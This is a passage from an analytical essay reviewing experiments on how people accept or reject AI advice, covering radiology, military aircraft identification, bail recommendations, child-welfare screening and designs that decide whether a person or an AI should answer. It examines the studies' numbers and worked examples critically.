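If radiologists combine an AI's predictions poorly with their own readings, a hospital may do better to divide the scans between the radiologists and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for one condition, airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs that can be fluid, pus or blood. For each level of the AI's prediction, they compared the errors made by the AI alone, by a radiologist alone and by a radiologist who could see the prediction. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

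When a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should read almost every scan alone, because the radiologist's time costs more than the errors it prevents. As that cost rises, radiologists should read more of the scans, up to 51 percent, and they should read most of these without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own information, it would be better to show them the prediction on most scans once missed diagnoses became expensive. Even if each missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI would still read 21 percent of scans alone, because a radiologist who used the prediction properly would reach the same decision on them.

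Given how the radiologists actually behaved, the division of scans between them and the AI that led to the fewest serious errors would also save about $4.90 per patient compared with having a radiologist read everything. But nobody in the experiment worked under such a system. Radiologists who knew that the AI had passed a scan to them might infer that it was difficult and read it differently. The calculation also divides scans for one condition at a time, while a real X-ray can show several.

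### Cadets, the public and advice about aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. Cadets are not yet officers, but they receive training in military decisions and the use of AI. The members of the public were 25 or younger and had attended university. They came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Sweden.

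Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. On most trials, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. They randomly chose whether the advice was right.

The table gives the published results for the five easier trials, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

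| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The percentages in the second row understate how often people accepted wrong advice when they received it, because about half of the trials had correct advice. Kahn and colleagues analyzed only the trials with wrong advice and estimate that the public switched to it 18 percent of the time and the cadets 8 percent. They adjusted these estimates for age, sex, performance in practice rounds, and attitudes to and experience of AI.

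The counts in the third row seem to include trials in which participants already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. If about half of the 516 recommendations to cadets were correct, 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down almost nine in ten of the correct ones. But cadets had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly during practice, so their first answers must often have matched the correct advice. Including such trials would also explain why the two groups have almost identical figures. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, but these counts do not support that. To test it, they would need to count only the trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer.

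Even a high rate of rejection would not necessarily be algorithm aversion. The researchers chose the advice at random, so the AI was right only about half the time. Participants had no way to know this, and someone told that an AI had been extensively tested could reasonably expect it to do better. Anyone who did overestimated this AI, and would have been right to ignore it if their own answers were better than chance. The researchers did not ask participants how often they thought the AI was right, so the experiment cannot show how many people were in that position.

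Cadets switched on 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and on 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. For the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets judge advice better. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it could not improve accuracy here because the advisers described as extensively tested were right no more often than the others.

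It is also unclear how much of the difference between the groups came from military training, because Kahn and colleagues could not separate its effect from the effects of country and year. The cadets attended one American academy and took part in 2025, while the public came from several countries and took part in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT made chatbots familiar. In practice rounds without time pressure, the public identified only 52 percent of the aircraft correctly, so many of them may not have understood the task well enough to check the AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues did adjust for practice scores.

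### A risk score for judges

Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide soon after an arrest whether to release a person without payment or demand cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and eight or so facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment in which the judge saw the recommendation in randomly selected cases.

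The researchers also calculated the recommendation in the other cases, which shows how often the judge would have disagreed with it anyway.

| Recommendation | Judge decided otherwise without seeing it | Judge decided otherwise after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Release without payment | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (56.7%) | 162 of 335 (48.4%) |
| All cases | 284 of 943 (30.1%) | 232 of 948 (24.5%) |

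Seeing the recommendation reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, about a fifth of what it would otherwise have been. The judge still rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail.

It is difficult to establish whether those rejections were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a person held on bail would have done if released. Random assignment solves part of this problem by letting researchers compare errors between the two groups without knowing the total in either. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 600 people who cause no trouble and 150 who do. With it, the numbers are 620 and 160. If 700 people in each group would have caused no trouble, the judge wrongly demanded bail from 100 of them in the first group and 80 in the second. Adding the mistaken releases gives 250 errors in the first group and 240 in the second.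 If 800 people in each group would have caused no trouble, both totals would rise by 100 and the difference would still be 10.

In the experiment, the judge made errors at about the same rate with and without the recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimate that following the algorithm in every case would have led to more errors than the judge made when predicting missed court dates or new violent crimes. It would have meant requiring bail from more people who would have caused no trouble. On this evidence, rejecting many of the recommendations was reasonable and does not count as algorithm aversion. The comparison of decisions does not measure how accurate the judge thought the algorithm was, so the judge may have overestimated its accuracy, underestimated it, or been about right.

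### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study what professionals do when a real system gives wrong information. Screeners on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them an algorithm that scores the family's risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child being placed outside the home is high enough, the system labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and screeners can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. For a time, faulty data caused the system to display some wrong scores.

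De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen. The screeners took the system into account. Before it arrived, they had investigated 58 percent of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. But they did not follow it automatically, investigating 66 percent of all reports that displayed the label and 57 percent of those that displayed it by mistake.

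The screeners did better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Later decisions suggest they chose well. After visiting the families, social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated reports that should have scored higher, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated reports.

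De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Screeners could still look up the family's records, which contained correct information even when the algorithm had used wrong figures. They also heard the call, and they had learned to make these decisions before the algorithm existed. Screeners who had only worked with the score might have done worse.

These results show more about how carefully screeners used the scores than about how reliable they believed the scores to be. A score counts as wrong here if it differs from the algorithm's correct output, but even a correctly calculated score can mislead. Screeners who overrode a mistaken label also may not have known it was mistaken. They may have trusted the score in general and investigated fewer of these reports because the calls sounded less worrying.

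### What records of overrides leave out

Courts, hospitals and public agencies often have records of when staff followed a system and when they overrode it. Frequent overrides do not necessarily mean that staff think the system is inaccurate. A screener may believe that a high score correctly predicts a child's future and still not open an investigation, because the score covers only some of what the screener has to consider. For example, a colleague may have investigated the same family last week. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that trust in a system and adherence to it are different things in such work.

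Following a recommendation can be just as ambiguous. A screener who doubts a mandatory label may investigate anyway because getting a supervisor's approval takes time. Judges may comply because they fear blame if they overrule an algorithm and are wrong, as in the model by McLaughlin and Spiess. Both would be recorded as agreeing with the advice despite their low opinion of it.

Records also include decisions that people would have made without the system. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched about 70 percent of the recommendations the judge had not seen. The match was about 75 percent when the judge had seen the recommendations, and that figure alone might suggest that the judge relied heavily on the algorithm.

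*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) takes physicians' agreement with an AI as an indication of their confidence in it, but agreement doesn't show how reliable they thought it was. Physicians saw the AI's diagnosis, which was right about two thirds of the time, and then chose their own from a list. When the AI was right, they chose the same diagnosis 64 percent of the time. But without the AI, physicians chose the correct diagnosis in 45 percent of those cases, so most of the matches would probably have occurred anyway. In the other 36 percent of cases, physicians who chose a different diagnosis could have thought the AI was unreliable or simply felt sure of their own judgment.

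To find out what its staff believe, an organisation would have to ask them. For example, screeners could estimate how many of 100 families with a score of 18 or more will have a child placed outside the home. The county could then compare these estimates with what happened to similar families and, separately, with how often each screener overrode the system.

### Why clinicians set advice aside

Researchers can also learn why professionals reject advice by asking them to think aloud as they work. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive-care clinicians talked through decisions about real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommended doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It chose among 25 dose combinations for each four-hour period, having learned from past patients' records which ones were associated with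 fewer deaths.

The clinicians fell into four groups. Some ignored the AI throughout, some accepted part of its advice in every decision, and others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The fourth group negotiated, following one part of a recommendation and changing or delaying another. If the AI recommends more fluids and a vasopressor, a clinician might give the fluids now and wait to see whether the patient still needs the vasopressor. A record that allowed only "followed" or "overrode" would probably count this as an override, even though the AI had influenced the treatment.

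Twenty-four experienced clinicians generally had more confidence in the AI when the interface explained its recommendations, but the explanations did not appear to change how often they agreed with it. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect on agreement, so the result does not prove that greater confidence made no difference.

The study and the earlier research it reviews suggest several reasons for rejecting advice that have little to do with a low estimate of the AI's general accuracy. Clinicians see themselves as experts and may resent a tool that limits their autonomy. They want to know how researchers have tested a system before they rely on it for a particular patient, and they dislike tools that add work. Earlier studies also found that clinicians' experience often affected whether they accepted advice more than the quality of the advice did. In those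 studies, experienced clinicians dismissed good and bad advice alike, while novices followed too much bad advice.

Specialists also disagree about the best treatment for sepsis, and patients can die even after excellent care. Some critics argue that the AI's recommendations differ from good practice because its developers evaluated it in a flawed way. Without an accepted standard for the correct dose, nobody can say whether the clinicians overestimated the AI's reliability.

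### Asking the public about accuracy

The West Point study included survey questions that the public had also answered. Participants rated seven statements about AI from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or said that they did not know. The table shows four of the statements, slightly shortened. Each figure is the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement | Public | Cadets |
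|---|---|---|
| AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans | +26.6 | −6.9 |
| AI has many beneficial applications | +72.5 | +87.7 |
| AI is exciting | +61.6 | +79.5 |
| AI is sinister | +6.9 | −32.8 |

Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public but less convinced of its accuracy. The researchers combined all seven statements into a trust score from 0 to 1, and cadets scored slightly higher, at 0.61 compared with 0.59. Only one of the statements was about accuracy, so the higher score doesn't mean that cadets thought AI was more accurate.

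One possible reason the combined score did not predict who followed wrong advice is that six of its seven statements concern ethics, danger, excitement or usefulness. Averaging all seven could have hidden even a strong link between beliefs about accuracy and behaviour. The researchers tested only whether the score was linked to accepting wrong advice, and did not report whether people who thought AI was accurate rejected correct advice less often.

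The public's answer about accuracy does not show that people overestimated AI, because the statement could refer to any AI, any humans and any task. Someone thinking of chest X-rays would have had good grounds to agree, since CheXpert was more accurate than most of the radiologists who tried it. The algorithm in Dane County would have made more mistakes than the judge, so someone thinking of bail decisions would have had good grounds to disagree.

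Comparing users with non-users is also difficult because people do not always know when they are using AI. The survey asked whether participants had used each of nine kinds of technology, such as translation apps, search engines and digital assistants, and whether they thought each one used AI. Kahn and colleagues counted people as having more experience if they had used these tools and recognised them as AI. Someone who used a translation app every day without realising it used AI would therefore score lower than someone who used it as often and knew that it did. Differences in opinion between high and low scorers could come from what they know about AI as well as from how much they use it.

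To find out whether non-users overestimate AI, researchers would have to ask them how accurate they expect a particular kind of answer to be, and have such answers checked independently. A survey question might be, "If you put 100 questions about this week's news to this assistant, how many would it answer correctly?" Journalists could check a sample of the assistant's answers, and researchers could compare the result with users' and non-users' estimates.

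Even then, using the assistant might raise users' opinion of it, as happened when people planned events with GPT-4's advice. Asking people the same survey question before and after they started using the assistant could separate the opinion that led them to try it from the opinion they formed by using it.

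## AI that recommends who should decide or whose answer to trust

Ana chooses between her own reading and the program's by comparing how accurate she thinks each is, and she may be wrong about both. A system with both track records could make the comparison for her and advise her to trust the program on one scan and herself on the next. She could benefit from this advice without judging the program's accuracy correctly. But she could also reject it, just as she rejects the program's readings, and if people reject such advice often enough, it is worth nothing.

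### How much depends on people accepting the advice

Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time on a task with two possible answers, a person is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent.

| AI | Person | Cases in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | 14 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 |

The person and the AI disagree in 38 cases, and exactly one of them is right in each. A recommender that picks the right one 75 percent of the time gets 28.5 of the 38 correct. Adding the 56 cases that both get right, the team scores 84.5 if the person always follows the recommendation, compared with 80 for the AI alone.

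Now suppose that people accept the recommendation in a random 60 percent of cases and otherwise keep their own answer. In the disagreements, accepting yields 0.6 × 28.5 = 17.1 correct answers. Keeping their own answer yields 0.4 × 14 = 5.6. The team's total is 56 + 17.1 + 5.6 = 78.7, so it does worse than the AI would have done alone. People would have to accept about 69 percent of the recommendations just to match the AI. (They could do better than this if they mostly rejected the bad recommendations, but here they reject good and bad ones equally often.)

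The recommender also has to be accurate. Always recommending the AI's answer would be right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63 percent. If a recommender is right less often than that, the team will be less accurate than the AI alone, even if people always follow the recommendations.

### Estimating who is right on each case

*Who Should I Trust* describes a recommender for a simple task, guessing whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from five facts, such as age and occupation. The AI's chance of being right was easy to estimate because it gave a probability with each answer, and these probabilities matched how often it was right. The researchers predicted the person's accuracy from earlier answers rather than stated confidence, because they had found no statistical relationship between people's stated confidence and their accuracy in a small study.

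Each participant first judged 20 people without help. Software turned these answers into a set of if-then rules, which the participant could edit. For each new case, the system looked up the ten most similar people whose incomes it knew, used the rules to predict what the participant would have answered for each of them, and checked those predicted answers. Less similar people counted for less:

estimated chance of being right = average over the ten of [*w* × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − *w*) × 0.5]

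The weight *w* is 2 ÷ (2 + *d*), where *d* is the distance between the two cases in the data. Suppose all ten people are at a distance of 0.5, so that *w* is 0.8, and the participant would have been right about eight of them. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 74 percent. If the AI's confidence in its own answer is 65 percent, the system favours the participant.

The researchers tested the estimates on 30 people who answered 20 further cases without AI. In cases where only the person or only the AI was right, the system favoured the right one 76.4 percent of the time, close to the 75 percent in the worked example. A simpler rule, which favoured the AI whenever its confidence was above 70 percent, did so 66.7 percent of the time.

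In the main experiment, with 289 participants, one group saw the AI's answer, a sentence saying whether they or the AI probably had the better chance of being right, and two gauges showing the estimated chances. Another group saw the AI's answer straight away if the estimates favoured the AI, but only after giving their own answer if the estimates favoured them. A third version withheld the AI's answer when the estimates favoured the participant.

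| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 70.0% |
| People alone | 72.1% |
| AI's answer with its confidence | 72.0% |
| Both estimates displayed | 75.8% |
| Order changed | 76.7% |
| AI's answer sometimes withheld | 75.4% |

Only the group with the changed order did significantly better than the group that saw the AI's confidence. The displayed estimates are the clearest example of a recommendation that people could refuse. The evidence that they helped is suggestive (p = 0.078).

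Participants also got roughly half, or slightly more, of the 7-point gain that the display could have given them. People working alone were right on 80 percent of the cases that the AI got right. Together with the 76.4 percent figure, this implies that people who always obeyed the system would have got about 79 percent right. The calculation is rough because the 76.4 percent comes from a different group of people.

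The improvement came mainly from people agreeing less with the AI when it was wrong. When it was right, agreement did not differ significantly between the new designs and the display of its confidence. The advice therefore seems to have helped people who follow an AI too readily, like Ben, more than people who ignore it, like Ana. There was less room for people to agree more with the AI when it was right, though, because they already knew the answer in most of those cases.

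Of the 59 participants who saw the display, 19 said afterwards that they had followed whichever of the two had the higher estimate, and 15 said they had ignored the estimates altogether. Others consulted them only when they disagreed with the AI or felt unsure. Fourteen doubted that a system could judge their ability, and one objected that it "did not actually know about me". The results do not show how many of those who ignored the estimates also doubted them. Some may have thought the estimates were accurate and trusted themselves anyway.

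### Rules for when to use the AI

An adviser can also give general rules, such as "ignore the AI on images of busy streets at night". Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to learn such rules from data. They first recorded how people answered without an AI and when they chose to use one. Their algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases where people were choosing wrongly and where it was usually best to make the same choice, either using the AI or ignoring it.

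A language model wrote a description of each group. In the team's earlier research, participants described the groups themselves, and only half of them did so accurately. The software improved each description by finding cases that the description failed to separate. For example, the model first described one group of images as highways at night in various weather. The software then found an image outside the group, a crowded city street at night, that matched this description too well, and the model revised its text to specify uncongested highways.

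Mozannar and colleagues tested the rules in training and on a dashboard. In training, participants tried an example from each group, found out whether they and the AI were right, and read the rule along with human and AI accuracy on that group. The dashboard showed the relevant rule beside the AI's answer, as a recommendation to use or ignore the answer. The tasks were spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and taking a multiple-choice quiz on academic subjects, for which GPT-3.5 provided answers and explanations.

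| | Traffic lights | Quiz |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With the AI and training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With the AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With the AI, training and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Recommendations without training did not clearly help on either task. Accuracy on traffic lights rose from 77.2 to 81.4 percent, but the rise was not statistically significant. On the quiz, accuracy fell by about 5 points and people took 6 seconds longer per question. Mozannar and colleagues call the fall weakly significant, but the p-value was 0.10 after they corrected for multiple comparisons, so it could easily be chance. Training alone improved accuracy on traffic lights (p = 0.042) and made no difference on the quiz. Even the participants without training had read a summary of how accurate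 people and the AI were on average, so the experiment does not show how recommendations would work for someone who knew nothing about the AI.

Following the rules for traffic lights could improve accuracy only slightly. In a simulation, a team that followed them wherever they applied, and otherwise chose at random between the person's answer and the AI's, got about 82 percent of the images right, only 3 points more than the AI alone. On the quiz, GPT-3.5 often wrote in its explanations that it could not answer, so participants may already have known when to be careful.

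It is also unclear whether people rejected the recommendations or followed bad ones, because Mozannar and colleagues report how often participants pressed a button to use the AI's answer, but not how often they did what the dashboard recommended. Trained participants who also saw recommendations pressed the button on 67 percent of the traffic-light images, compared with 26 percent after training alone, but were no more accurate. Seeing recommendations hardly changed how often untrained participants pressed it, so if the recommendations caused the increase, they did so only in people who had learned the rules first.

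### Letting the AI hand over cases

An AI can also decide whether it or a person answers. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues compared people who could hand images to an AI with an AI that could hand images to people. The task was to match each of 100 photographs to one of ten categories, such as breeds of dog. Participants knew the AI's overall accuracy but did not see its answers before deciding whether to delegate.

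| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People delegating to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI delegating to people | 87.0% |

The AI gave each of its answers a score that estimated the chance it was right. When the score was below 71.7 percent, the average accuracy of people working alone, the AI passed the image to its human partner. Working with a partner improved the AI's results in all but three of 146 pairings.

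If someone had known in advance whether the person or the AI would be right about each image, the best possible score would have been 89.9 percent. These figures imply that when only one of them was right, the AI's rule gave the image to that one about nine times in ten. That is much better than the 75 percent recommender in the worked example, so people could refuse more of its recommendations before the benefit was lost. If people had accepted the AI's division of the images only 60 percent of the time, at random, and classified the rest themselves, the score would have been 0.6 × 87.0 + 0.4 × 71.7, or 80.9 percent, which is still better than the AI alone.

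However, nobody in the experiment could refuse, because the AI did not hand over any images while people were working. Participants classified all 100 images, and Fügener and colleagues calculated afterwards what would have happened if the AI had passed on only some of them. People who received only the images that were difficult for an AI might try harder, get discouraged or object to the arrangement. The 87 percent is an estimate of how well the AI's rule could work with people who cooperate fully.

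The result does not depend on a strong AI. When the researchers reduced the resolution of the images, the AI's accuracy dropped to 54 percent and people working alone got 48 percent right. With the best cut-off for handing over images, the AI and people together got about 63 percent right. The researchers found that cut-off by trying many on the same data, but the AI and people together did better than either alone at every cut-off below 95 percent.

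### Why people delegated badly

Handing images over to an AI improved people's accuracy by only about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Fügener and colleagues considered whether people lacked a good rule for delegating, did not want to delegate, or did not know which images they would get wrong. They use the term metaknowledge for the ability to judge what one knows. It resembles believed own accuracy, but concerns how well a person can tell the cases they will get right from those they will get wrong.

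To separate these explanations, they ran a second experiment in which 453 people rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate every image it rated below 4. For another group, the software delegated those images automatically.

| | Images delegated | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 13% | 74.8% |
| Advice to delegate when unsure | 34% | 76.7% |
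| Automatic delegation when unsure | 34% | 77.5% |

People who received the advice delegated as many images as the software did when it enforced the rule, so they seem to have accepted the advice. But accuracy rose by only 2 to 3 points, to about what the AI achieved alone, and only the group with automatic delegation did significantly better than the group without advice. The researchers conclude that people were willing to use the AI but handed over the wrong images. Participants delegated the images they felt unsure about, but among images that fewer than 70 percent of people classified correctly, average certainty had no detectable relationship with difficulty.

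This account explains much of the failure, although participants had some idea of what they knew. In the group without advice, people who kept an image were right 43 percent of the time at the lowest level of certainty, then 52, 68 and 87 percent as certainty rose. The finding about difficult images also comes from averages across people. If half of the participants recognised a rare breed of dog and felt sure, while the other half did not and felt unsure, each person's certainty would be a good guide to whether they were right, but the average for that image would be middling. The advice also took no account of the AI's chance of being right, so a person who was fairly sure could hand an image to an AI whose answer was no better than a guess.

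Participants knew the AI's overall accuracy, so overestimating it probably wasn't their main problem. Their mistake was closer to Ana's, but hers is a single error about her average accuracy. Someone could know exactly how accurate they and the AI are on average and still delegate the wrong cases.

### Experts who could silence an AI or overrule it

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied people who could take authority away from an AI as well as reject its answers. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed teams and competed in 24 matches, choosing their AI teammates from 16 systems. The researchers recorded 387 decisions about delegation and 1,440 about whether to adopt an AI's answer.

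Each round opened with a toss-up, a question that any player or AI could buzz in to answer. A wrong answer barred the whole team from that question. Teams could mute an AI before any toss-up, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game. In one game, an AI buzzed early and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its team muted it immediately.

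Eight of the nine teams scored more points on average than they would have if they had never muted an AI. Together they captured 79 percent of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how each AI would perform. They muted an AI too late in 73 percent of cases and too early in 18 percent. These estimates are uncertain because nobody knows who would have answered a question if an AI had not buzzed first.

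The team that won a toss-up then got a three-part bonus question. For each part, the players agreed on a first answer, saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AIs, and chose a final answer. They saw an AI's suggestions even if it was muted, so a team could decide that an AI buzzed recklessly but still knew a lot. Players' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time and their final answers 81.7 percent. An AI picked at random from the two was right 59.4 percent of the time.

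Teams seldom failed to adopt a correct AI answer when their own was wrong (3.9 percent) or gave up a correct answer for a wrong one (1.7 percent). But when one AI shared a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5 percent of the time. This is understandable, since two of the three sources agreed on the wrong answer. Skilled players did not always use the AIs well, and one of the strongest teams often rejected good suggestions.

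The AIs did not propose who should decide in either part of the game. Players had to work that out from the AIs' confidence scores, explanations and past performance. When players disagreed with an AI, using its confidence score to choose between the two answers worked little better than chance. In the worked example, a recommender that was right in 52 percent of disagreements would give a team 75.8 correct answers, about 4 fewer than the AI alone, even if people always followed the recommender.

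### Advising on how to reach a decision

An AI can advise people on how to decide without saying whose answer to trust. *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) describes a "meta-system" that manages the exchange between a person and an AI adviser. It could send a decision to an outside reviewer or warn the person that people often get similar cases wrong.

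The right action for the meta-system depends on who is right. If both the person and the AI are right, it should do nothing. If only the person is right, it should encourage them to ignore the AI, perhaps by pointing out that the AI's training data included few similar cases. If only the AI is right, the meta-system should try to persuade the person to accept its answer. If both are wrong, it can offer little guidance, because it doesn't have the right answer either. The hard part is working out which situation applies, the same problem that the income experiment was meant to solve.

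Chan and colleagues built a narrower system, Ardent, which chooses which explanations of the AI's answer to show and in what order. The person gives an answer, sees the AI's, looks at as many explanations as they like, and then decides. In designing Ardent, Chan and colleagues assumed that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule after each explanation.

Suppose Ana is 80 percent sure that a scan shows pneumonia, but the program labels it clear. She then sees two explanations. She considers the first three times as likely if the scan is clear as if it shows pneumonia, and the second twice as likely. Together they raise her belief that the scan is clear from 20 to 60 percent. In the model, people choose each answer with a probability equal to their belief in it, so Ana would now accept the program's answer 60 percent of the time.

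Ardent has to learn which explanations a person finds persuasive. It keeps many guesses about this, picks one at random, favoring those with better support, and shows explanations in the order the guess implies. It then gives more weight to guesses that fit the person's final answer. Chan and colleagues report that Ardent consistently did better than competing systems in simulations and in an image classification experiment.

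However, Ardent's formal goal is to maximise how often people take the AI's proposed action, whether or not the AI is right. Chan and colleagues expect good explanations to show that a wrong answer makes no sense. But if people found some kinds of explanation convincing even when the AI was wrong, Ardent would learn to show more of them. A system that learned only from agreement could therefore raise people's opinion of an AI without improving their decisions. Similarly, longer explanations raised people's estimates of accuracy in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

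Less is known about how people respond to advice on which steps or criteria to use, such as the advice that Benk and Sokol propose for their hiker. The closest evidence comes from the second experiment by Fügener and colleagues, in which the researchers advised people to delegate when unsure. People largely accepted this sensible advice but gained little from it, because they were bad at judging when they were unsure. They might respond differently if the advice came from an AI.

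The designs described so far differ in how much they let the person refuse.

| Design | What the system recommends or decides | What the person can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed estimates, *Who Should I Trust* | Whether the person or the AI is likelier to be right | The recommendation and the AI's answer |
| Changed order, *Who Should I Trust* | Whether the person answers before seeing the AI's answer | The AI's answer, but not the order |
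| Learned rules, Mozannar and colleagues | Whether to use the AI on this kind of case | The recommendation and the AI's answer |
| AI delegating to people, Fügener and colleagues | Who classifies each image | Nothing |
| Quiz tournament, Gor and colleagues | Nothing about who should decide | The AI's answers and its permission to buzz |
| Ardent, Chan and colleagues | Which explanations to show | The AI's answer and any further explanations |

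The largest gain from having an AI decide who should answer was 10 points over the AI alone, in the experiment where people could not refuse its decision. Gains were smaller and statistically uncertain when people saw an explicit recommendation about whose answer to trust and could reject it, and accuracy fell on the quiz questions. The experiments also used different tasks and recommenders, so the option to refuse may not explain the difference.

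### Whether people overestimate these recommendations too

If people overestimate how reliable an AI's answers are, they may also overestimate its advice about whose answer to trust. None of these experiments can show whether they do, because the researchers did not compare how often people thought the recommendations were right with how often they were. In the income experiment, participants rated their trust in the estimates from 1 to 7, and the researchers had separately found that the system favoured the right side 76.4 percent of the time. As with other trust scales, these ratings cannot be compared with a percentage, so they don't show whether participants overestimated the system.

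People could easily overestimate a recommender from the results they see. In the worked example, someone who always obeyed it would get 84.5 percent of cases right and might credit the recommender with all of them. But in 56 of every 100 cases the person and the AI are both right, so any recommendation would have led to the correct answer. In the cases where the advice matters, the recommender is right only 75 percent of the time.

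Overestimating a recommender does no harm if it is good enough to follow anyway. A person who thinks it is right in 95 percent of disagreements should still follow it if the true figure is 75 percent. If the true figure is 52 percent, the same belief would lead the person to follow a recommender that does worse than simply copying the AI. People can overestimate a recommender and still reject its advice, for the same reasons they reject an AI's answers. They could also overestimate a further system that advised them on whether to trust the recommender.

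A defender of these designs could reply that a recommender's record is easier to check. When there are two possible answers and the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right, so users could tally how often the recommender chose correctly without understanding how the AI works. They could also keep separate tallies for different kinds of case, much as Mozannar and colleagues showed participants how people and the AI had performed on each group of images.

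But keeping the tally requires knowing the correct answers, just as recording the AI's own accuracy does, and the tally grows more slowly because only disagreements count. Suppose Ana wants to be reasonably sure that the recommender beats the rule of always trusting the AI, which would be right in 63 percent of disagreements. She would need about 54 disagreements, or roughly 140 cases. Measuring the AI's own accuracy with the same margin of error, about 12 percentage points either way, would take about 46 cases. Checking the recommender separately for each kind of scan would take many more.

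The tally also requires the person and the AI to answer each case independently. In the income experiment, participants who saw the estimates also saw the AI's answer before giving theirs, so nobody can tell from their final answers who would have been right alone. The researchers therefore had to test the estimates on people working without the AI. Delegation causes the same problem, because the person never answers the cases the AI takes. To keep checking such a system, a hospital would have to ask its radiologists to read some scans that the system would otherwise have given to the AI.

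People may not act on an AI's good record even when they can see it. Fügener and colleagues ran another experiment in which 141 people saw the correct answer, their own and the AI's after every image, while 149 others saw none of this. Both groups delegated about 12 percent of images, and both got just over half right. The AI got 77 percent right, so most people who had feedback could have seen that it was far better than they were. The median participant in each group delegated only one image in 100, which also weakens the researchers' claim that people are willing to use the AI. However, participants did so much worse than in the earlier experiments that some may not have been paying attention.

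The quiz players learned much more from experience. When their two AIs gave different answers, teams picked the right one 27 percent of the time at first and 75 percent by the end of a session of about two hours. In the in-person tournament, they also tended to choose the AIs that scored best, although nobody had told them how good each one was. These players were experts competing in a game they enjoyed, and they could discuss each mistake with their teammates. The people classifying images worked alone online, for 5 cents per correct answer.

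## Showing confidence, holding back advice and combining judgments

An AI that recommends whose answer to trust gives people one more piece of advice to accept or reject. Designers can instead change what people believe about each answer, usually by showing how confident the AI is, or change which answers people see. They can also combine the AI's answer with the person's by a fixed rule, so that the person doesn't have to weigh the AI's answer. These remedies would affect Ana, who overestimates the program but trusts herself even more, differently from Emil, who rates the program above his own reading but gives its label too little weight.

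### Showing how confident the AI is

Participants in the lie-detection experiment relied less on a weak AI once they knew its accuracy, but Ana would go on ignoring the program. A confidence score for each scan could have more effect on her decisions. Suppose the program's scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often it is right, and out of every 100 scans it states 95 percent on 40 and 53 percent on the other 60. It then gets 38 of the 40 and about 32 of the 60 right, or 70 in all. If Ana believes the scores and is about 90 percent sure of each of her readings, she should accept the program's label on the 40 scans and keep her own reading on the rest, and she can do this without changing her opinion of her own accuracy.

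Emil would still refuse, because he gives the program so little weight that even a score of 95 percent would not outweigh his own reading.

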